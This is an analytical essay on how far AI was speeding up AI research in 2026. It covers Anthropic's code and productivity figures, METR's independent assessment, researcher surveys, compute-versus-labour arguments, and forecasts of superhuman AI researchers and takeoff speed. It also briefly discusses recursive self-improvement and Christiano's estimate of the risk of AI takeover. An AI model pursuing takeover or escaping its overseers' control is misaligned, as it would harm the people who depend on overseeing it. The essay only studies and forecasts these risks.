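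Developers might also train agents by rewarding work that AI reviewers accept. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' two papers. But human experts rejected both papers too, so we can't tell from this whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research or simply reject nearly everything.

A system might also outpace experts at improving AI without choosing a scientific question of the kind in the August study, because its goal could remain a more capable model for the same money. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential for speeding up AI development, and they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on it. The switch to the transformer, which produced most of the progress in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues measured, suggests that some of it does. The transformer's inventors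 could confirm that it worked by measuring how well it translated sentences, but someone first had to suggest abandoning the kind of network that most of the field was using.

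## How much is AI already speeding up the development of AI?

AI can speed up research even if humans still come up with every idea. A researcher who can write and run an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week will learn more in a year. Estimates of the speedup in 2026 range from about 1.1 to 12 times, partly because people are measuring different things.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to match what they do with it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they did in an earlier period. Labour uplift is usually much larger, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and some progress comes from bigger training runs instead of better ideas.

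### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 figure by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left the errors alone, so it didn't save four years of work.

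Coding is also only part of research. In one common economic model, research output is proportional to code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*), where *a* is coding's share of the job. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 1.5 when coding is a fifth of the job, by 2 when it is a third, and by 2.8 when it is half.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that every standard model he tried implied a labour uplift above 2 at Anthropic from coding agents alone. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. The assumption matters because if only half of the new code is worth having, the first example above gives 1.6 instead of 2.

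Results on a single step of research are even harder to translate into overall progress. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic can't expect a 52-fold gain in its own training runs, because its engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements there.

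Counting code also misses any help AI gives with decisions. Anthropic's staff collected 129 moments when one of their researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. The rise suggests that AI is starting to help with more than writing code, but the results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the sample included only cases where they had made a mistake.

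### How much faster people think they are

Surveys of researchers come closer to measuring labour uplift, provided the researchers can judge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the value they produced with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what they would have produced without it, depending on how METR worded the question.

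Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might spend an hour using it to build an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken her two working days. She has worked 16 times as fast, but if the chart is worth only an hour of her time, she has gained nothing. METR thinks value is the better guide to research progress, although people find it harder to judge.

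The respondents to METR's 2026 survey may also be poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers did randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20 percent of their time. If the survey respondents overestimated their time savings by the same 40 or so percentage points, those who reported a doubling in speed would be about 1.1 times as fast with AI, and those who reported a tripling about 1.4 times.

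The tools have improved a lot since that trial, so the error may have shrunk, but there are still signs that survey respondents exaggerate their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

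METR gathered new data on developers' speed in late 2025. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists this work among its efforts to better measure the acceleration of AI research. Such trials are becoming harder to interpret. Developers who know they may be randomly assigned to work without AI have little reason to submit tasks that are worth doing only with it, so the trial can miss the tasks on which AI helps most. Paying people to work without AI also costs more as AI improves.

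In a March 2026 poll answered by 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

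By October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff answered by clicking emoji in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat program, and that METR treats the answers as very loose evidence. The way a poll asks for a number may also inflate it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that people who say they are 12 times as productive would also say they are 1,100 percent more productive, though the two mean the same thing.

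### Ten times the tokens

Companies can also record what their researchers and agents do instead of relying on impressions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less time than people.

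In August, OpenAI also recorded its highest monthly number of experiments per researcher since it began counting in January 2025. AI may account for only part of the increase, because OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected its overall pace of progress to rise less than measures such as experiments per researcher.

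On 18 November, OpenAI published more data in a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Grendel1209, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This could be because chips were scarce, or because the agents' extra work went into planning, checking or writing up the same experiments.

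Grendel1209 sees the data as evidence against a large speedup at Anthropic, because the two companies' models are not very far apart. This inference is reasonable if both companies use AI in similar ways. But the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress, since a laboratory that used AI to choose better experiments could advance faster without running more.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

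The best evidence so far comes from an outside review of Anthropic's internal records, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

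Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared each Anthropic model's score with the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so it could include models the company never released. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

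The interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Models also already get almost everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure.

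When METR added models from all developers to the analysis, its estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate is the ratio of Anthropic's recent pace to its earlier pace, so a slow earlier period raises it. Anthropic's pace was relatively slow for a time before late 2025. If its earlier pace had been a fifth higher, a ratio of 1.9 would have been about 1.6.

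METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI.

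These estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has passed crossover. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase, AI contributes 0.8, or 40 percent of the total. But some of the total comes from larger training runs, not from research. If training compute supplied half of the earlier pace and still contributes that 0.5, people and everything else contribute 0.7, slightly less than AI. If the pace has instead risen to 1.4, the same calculation gives 0.32 for AI and 0.58 for people and everything else. So AI could be contributing slightly more than Anthropic's human researchers or much less, depending on which of METR's estimates is closer.

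AI contributes to AI development mostly through people who direct it. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" that this might soon change.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for a future model. The company argued that these details could help competitors go faster. METR was free to say publicly where the omissions affected its conclusions, and it acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. They have to trust it most on what might stop the acceleration, because Anthropic also removed the details of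 METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly to analyse data. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These facts are a reason for a second team to repeat the work, though they don't suggest that METR's estimate is too high or too low.

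### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of AI development. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Effective compute grows when training compute grows and when algorithms improve. Since METR found no faster growth in training compute, algorithms have to account for the whole increase. If algorithmic improvements supplied half of the earlier pace, their contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for the total to double, which means algorithms must improve three times as fast. If they supplied two thirds, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times, because neither the size of the speedup nor AI's share of it is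 certain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. On that assumption, if the supply of chips follows its past trend, research output rises with the square root of labour. Doubling output then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra then accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. A company that doubles efficiency once a year could keep that pace by doubling its effort every year. To double efficiency two and a half times a year, it would have to multiply its effort by about 5.7 every year. If new staff and chips only double its effort each year, AI has to supply a further 2.8-fold increase each year to keep the pace steady. She therefore thinks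 the labour uplift may need to be about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, because people in a team have to divide the work and explain it to one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

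Her estimate is close to the figure of 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls, but METR puts little weight on those polls, so the agreement adds little support. Her calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. The table below applies her first two steps to several of METR's estimates, assuming that algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and that AI caused the whole speedup.

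| Overall acceleration | How much faster algorithms must improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 |

The estimates of overall acceleration differ by a factor of less than three, but the estimates of labour uplift differ by a factor of 16. Cotra is right that if chips are on trend, the labour uplift must be well above the overall acceleration. We can't determine from METR's data whether that uplift is 3 or 20.

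Ryan Greenblatt had argued earlier in the year that even a much smaller uplift would be remarkable. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took the 4x claim to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

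### Better researchers or more chips?

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by late November he had two main objections to crediting AI with most of the speedup. One concerns experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train final models, but not in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend, which Tadepalli thinks is very unlikely because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips.

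He applies Greenblatt's rule, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. Under this rule, twice the usual experiment compute makes software progress about 1.37 times as fast. If software accounts for about two thirds of all progress, overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI.

In a later article, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if experiment compute grew in proportion to the labour uplift. With these exponents, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent when both rise by the same factor. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for labour, which roughly explains the conclusion.

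The objection is strong, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its experiment compute has grown. OpenAI's has grown significantly since 2025, so similar growth at Anthropic is plausible. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused the part of the speedup that came from those chips. Whether a speedup comes from AI or from more chips matters more for predicting future progress, because a company can copy its agents in minutes but may have to wait months for more chips.

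Tadepalli also objects that a large labour uplift has implications that researchers would probably reject. He had earlier calculated that with an uplift of 7, AI could account for progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. But if AI made everyone at Anthropic seven times as fast, the company would be better off losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, than giving up the best models.

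OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the compute or 40 percent of the staff. Under Greenblatt's rule, losing 30 percent of compute has the same effect as dividing labour by about 1.3. Tadepalli gets a similar answer from the staff figure because he assumes a team's value grows more slowly than its size. A labour uplift of 1.3 would raise the overall pace of AI development by only 10 to 12 percent.

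But the OpenAI survey compares new AI with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 and was already a capable coding assistant, so its figure of 1.3 leaves out everything that GPT-5.2 could already do. METR's acceleration is relative to a period that ended two months before GPT-5.2 came out, and labour uplift is relative to having no AI at all.

METR's early 2026 survey, taken when people were using models not much newer than GPT-5.2, found median gains in value of 1.4 to 2. As a rough correction, we can multiply these by 1.3, which gives a total labour uplift of about 1.8 to 2.6. The next table applies Greenblatt's rule to these figures, again assuming that software supplies two thirds of progress.

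| Labour uplift | Overall pace if experiment compute is on trend | Overall pace if experiment compute is twice the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.8 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.6 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |

An uplift of 2.6 with twice the usual experiment compute would match METR's main estimate of 1.9, but the uplift needed is probably somewhat larger, because the table ignores Cotra's point that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. The correction also combines surveys of two different groups, and most people in both worked outside Anthropic. Still, it shows that Anthropic's pace could have nearly doubled without anything like a tenfold uplift. An uplift of only 1.3 fits METR's main estimate badly, even with twice the compute, though it would fit the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers' models.

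Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. He argues that if a company's progress now depended mainly on the quality of its internal AI, a laboratory with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He adds that the research automation results in Google's safety report for Gemini 4 look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. The Google comparison is weaker evidence than his argument about compute. Google may have made up for less capable internal AI with more chips or better ideas, and he accepts that its unreleased models may still be behind.

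AI is therefore very probably speeding up work at Anthropic, and a labour uplift between 2 and 5 fits most of the evidence. The higher figures depend on staff polls or on the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on trend. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing how that compute has grown and asking its own researchers the questions that OpenAI asked.

### What outsiders could see

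The Associated Press reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, in a story carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's estimate is that the acceleration had begun about a year before that report.

The speedup was hard to see from outside because the models that showed it most clearly were not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later report for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of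 1.9 includes further internal models.

Even with perfect access, a doubling in the rate of progress takes time to detect. For example, an index that used to rise by one point a month might now rise by two, while any single model's score could be wrong by three points. A model released three months after the change would be only three points above the old trend, which chance could explain. Researchers would need scores from several more models to be confident that the rate had changed, and they would need even more time to tell a lasting change from a one-time jump.

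In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

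The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but the number 2 matters in Anthropic's safety commitments. According to Cotra, the company's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that it already had.

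In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If so, neither Anthropic nor the public recognised at the time that the models had crossed a threshold the company had set in advance to mark a change it considered important.

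People who follow the subject closely had different expectations. Mowshowitz had already concluded that progress was accelerating, and METR's assessment changed his views only slightly. He reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

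The measurements may get worse before they improve. METR's review of public models later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. METR had not tested Anthropic's unreleased models itself and relied on the company's scores and interviews with its staff. To notice the next change of pace sooner, an outside group would need regular access to those models and harder tests.

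## What would follow from a first step that looked ordinary?

A small advantage in self-improvement can go unnoticed for months and still decide who is ahead a few years later. Suppose two companies start level, but one has an AI that makes its research 5 percent faster every month while the other keeps working at the original pace. The table shows progress in months of work at the original pace.

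| Time since the start | Faster company's pace | Progress it has made | Its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 3.2 months | 5 days |
| 1 year | 1.8 times | 15.9 months | 4 months |
| 2 years | 3.2 times | 44.5 months | 20 months |
| 3 years | 5.8 times | 95.8 months | 5 years |

Nobody comparing the two companies' products after three months would notice a five-day lead. Customers would notice later than the staff, because a company can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it.

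The example assumes that the monthly gain never shrinks, but it would shrink if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect by default that researchers will speed up more and more as AI improves. She calculates that extending the recent acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year, but calls this extrapolation naive.

Faster progress also leaves less time to test each model and act on the results. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At twice the earlier pace, a company makes 22 weeks' worth of progress during such a review. At ten times the earlier pace, it makes more than two years' worth, so the reviewers would be describing models the company had long since replaced.

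### Can rivals catch up?

Google's return to the frontier in late 2026 is the best recent evidence that a lead in self-improvement doesn't last. Six months earlier, the best-known public models had been Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, had argued that Google DeepMind no longer belonged among the leading laboratories. Tadepalli had also written it off, mainly because he believed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then Google's new Gemini models, including one called Neon, did very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli argues that if being ahead helped a laboratory pull further ahead, the gap should have widened.

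OpenAI has kept up too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

So no company seems to have secured a lasting lead by November 2026, at least among public models. Nobody should have expected one so early, because in the table above the faster company is only four months ahead after a year, and a rival could make that up with one good idea or a large order of chips. We will find out whether leads last when AI does much more of the research than it does now.

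Rivals might also stay close by learning from the leader. Staff change jobs, researchers publish papers, and engineers can study a released model. Suppose the second company in the example learned everything the first one did, but always six months late. At first, that delay would equal about seven months of progress at the original pace. After three years, it would equal 29 months. The rival's AI would fall much further behind in what it could do, even though the delay was still six months.

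Some of this spread would happen through theft. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano warns that the leading laboratories are not secure enough to hold back a very powerful system. If they built one and delayed using it for safety reasons, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that the methods for building it would leak. He argues that they should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. The spread of ideas therefore makes it harder for any company to slow down, as well as for one company to dominate.

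An ordinary-looking first step gives institutions evidence while people can still act on it, which a sudden leap would not. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic while people were still directing the work, and forecasters changed their predictions within a week.

### The November forecasts

The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose, on its own, over a team of the best human researchers without AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* adds that it must work faster than people and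 be cheap enough to run in many copies.

If the contributions of people and AI simply added up, a company would reach this point near crossover, when AI contributes more than the human researchers do. In practice the definition is stricter than crossover, because AI now contributes mainly through people who direct it and would achieve far less if they all left.

The group also forecast top-expert-dominating AI, which would be better than the top human experts at virtually everything and could do all white-collar work. Its members put the chance of this before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), their individual dates for its arrival range from September 2027 to September 2028.

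Lifland and colleagues began with METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
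| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own simulation, filtered to match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, staff reports or automation figures, so they are not fully independent, and one error in those sources would shift several dates together. At least three of the simple extrapolations also leave out further speedup from automation, so their dates would be too late if the speedup continues.

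The toy model has a different weakness. Its estimate of about a year until superintelligence holds only if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips, and that is one of the main points in dispute.

The last method starts with a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which produces many possible histories from different guesses about unknown quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the remaining histories moved more slowly and the date fell later than February.

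In the typical history that passed the first filter, AI already had the research judgement of an average researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the August study in which agents abandoned reasonable ideas after weak tests, even if Anthropic's internal models were better than the one in the study. It also fits poorly with METR's finding that AI could still do little on its own. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the later ones.

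### A speedup the model had almost ruled out

Less than three months before METR's assessment, the AI Futures Model's estimated chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 was under 4 percent. That estimate used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group.

An outcome this surprising could mean that one of the model's rare, fast histories is coming true, that the model is wrong, or that the measurement is wrong. Filtering the histories accounts for only the first possibility. Suppose METR were ten times as likely to report such a figure if the speedup was real as if it was not. Someone who had given the speedup a 4 percent chance should then raise that to about 29 percent, which is still less likely than not. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusions. They published quickly because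 they thought the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

The AI Futures Project had already moved its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had, partly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

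Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because coding agents had improved faster than the three had expected. In August, they changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), but were somewhat more confident because they had better evidence.

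One of their new methods in August used the uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They subtracted 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimated how often the remainder doubled. An engineer who goes from 1.5 times the normal speed to twice has doubled the gain, from 0.5 to 1. This measure is sensible, but it depends on knowing the uplift, and the estimates from 2026 differ several-fold.

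A forecast that moves by a year within three months can't be very precise. Still, most recent errors have been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who had expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

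### Better at AI research, and at what else?

Tadepalli's main objection to these forecasts is that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Model treats AI that is better than experts at nearly everything as another milestone for the automated researchers to reach. But many people who expect slow progress doubt this step. They think AI companies will lack something that research inside a laboratory can't supply, such as data from other fields. A superhuman AI researcher might design an excellent method for learning to run a hospital and still have to wait for records of how hospitals run.

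The objection makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. For there to be a 35 percent chance of AI that beats experts at nearly everything by the end of that year, the researcher would need a 50 percent chance of producing such a system in time. If that chance were only 20 percent, the overall chance would be 14 percent.

Tadepalli is right that METR's evidence doesn't bear on this step, and he says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. His objection gives forecasters no reason to change their view of the step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to be quick, because a company could set its superhuman researchers to building broader systems. Christiano told Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance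 of competing with it. Both views depend on AI being able to learn a great deal about the world from limited contact with it. Humans do this fairly well, which suggests it is possible, but today's models need far more examples than people do.

Davidson (2026), who made the toy model, is less confident than the forecasters who used it. In *Updates from METR report*, he divides the feedback loop into three links and considers what METR's evidence implies about each. One link is how much extra research labour a more capable AI supplies, which now looks much greater than he had thought. Another is how much that labour raises total research effort when chips are limited. Anthropic's speedup is evidence against the extreme view that labour hardly matters without faster growth in training compute. But it doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

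The remaining link is how much progress a given research effort produces. Davidson points out that if AI didn't cause the speedup, then either research became easier, which would itself make an explosion more likely, or some other input, such as hiring or experiment compute, grew faster. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute did grow faster, so he can accept METR's figure without becoming much more confident in an explosion. Davidson concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but "could still go either way".

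Davidson's older work describes a more gradual spread of ability across jobs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year. Later, in *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and Tom Houlden gave a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into one year after AI had fully automated AI research.

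The disagreement is narrower than it used to be. Ege Erdil, who had measured the returns to research in chess programs, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil gave about 20 percent even though his middle estimate for full automation is still 2040.

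### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual progress, now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of AI taking over in that time closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he told Patel he was speaking for himself.

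In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano attributes the short-term danger to the growing automation of AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. He has described this mechanism for years, though his position now sounds like a conversion to Yudkowsky's view. His argument does not rely on a secret insight or a seed program that suddenly becomes far more capable. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described almost the same world in 2016, apart from the dates.

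In 2022 Christiano argued that the speed of takeoff could be forecast by measuring how fast AI improved while humans still did most of the work. METR has since made such a measurement and found a high rate. A gradualist who takes these measurements seriously should forecast earlier dates when the rate rises. Christiano's new forecast is also no more extreme than his earlier doubts, since he had long put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

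The forecast does fit poorly with the economic side of his 2018 argument. Under his test, a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028. At 3 percent annual growth, output would have risen by about 13 percent in the four years before, so the takeoff would count as fast. If factories and regulation held the economy back for several years after superintelligence, output might double over four years first. The takeoff would then count as slow, even though AI had surpassed people at nearly everything within a year.

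He had also expected that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. Patel asked him why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is a poor measure of value, because customers may gain far more than they pay, but slowing revenue growth would be surprising if AI was transforming the rest of the economy as fast as it was transforming AI research.

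Christiano now sees very little chance that the transition will look smooth. This view follows from gradualism, the expectation that each step will be small. Gradualism had reassured people that years of visible economic change would come first, but that reassurance has weakened.

### Drawing a line on a slope

Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement won't begin at a precise moment, and he expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually, too. He still finds it useful to speak of a point when the process has clearly begun. Companies and governments that want to act on such a point have to choose it in advance, and their choices differ in which developments they would detect.

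Anthropic set its threshold at double its earlier rate of progress. That threshold suits a series of small steps, because the company can reach it without any single model being impressive. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, which allows some warning. AI only has to be a plausible cause, so the company doesn't need to settle how much of the speedup came from chips.

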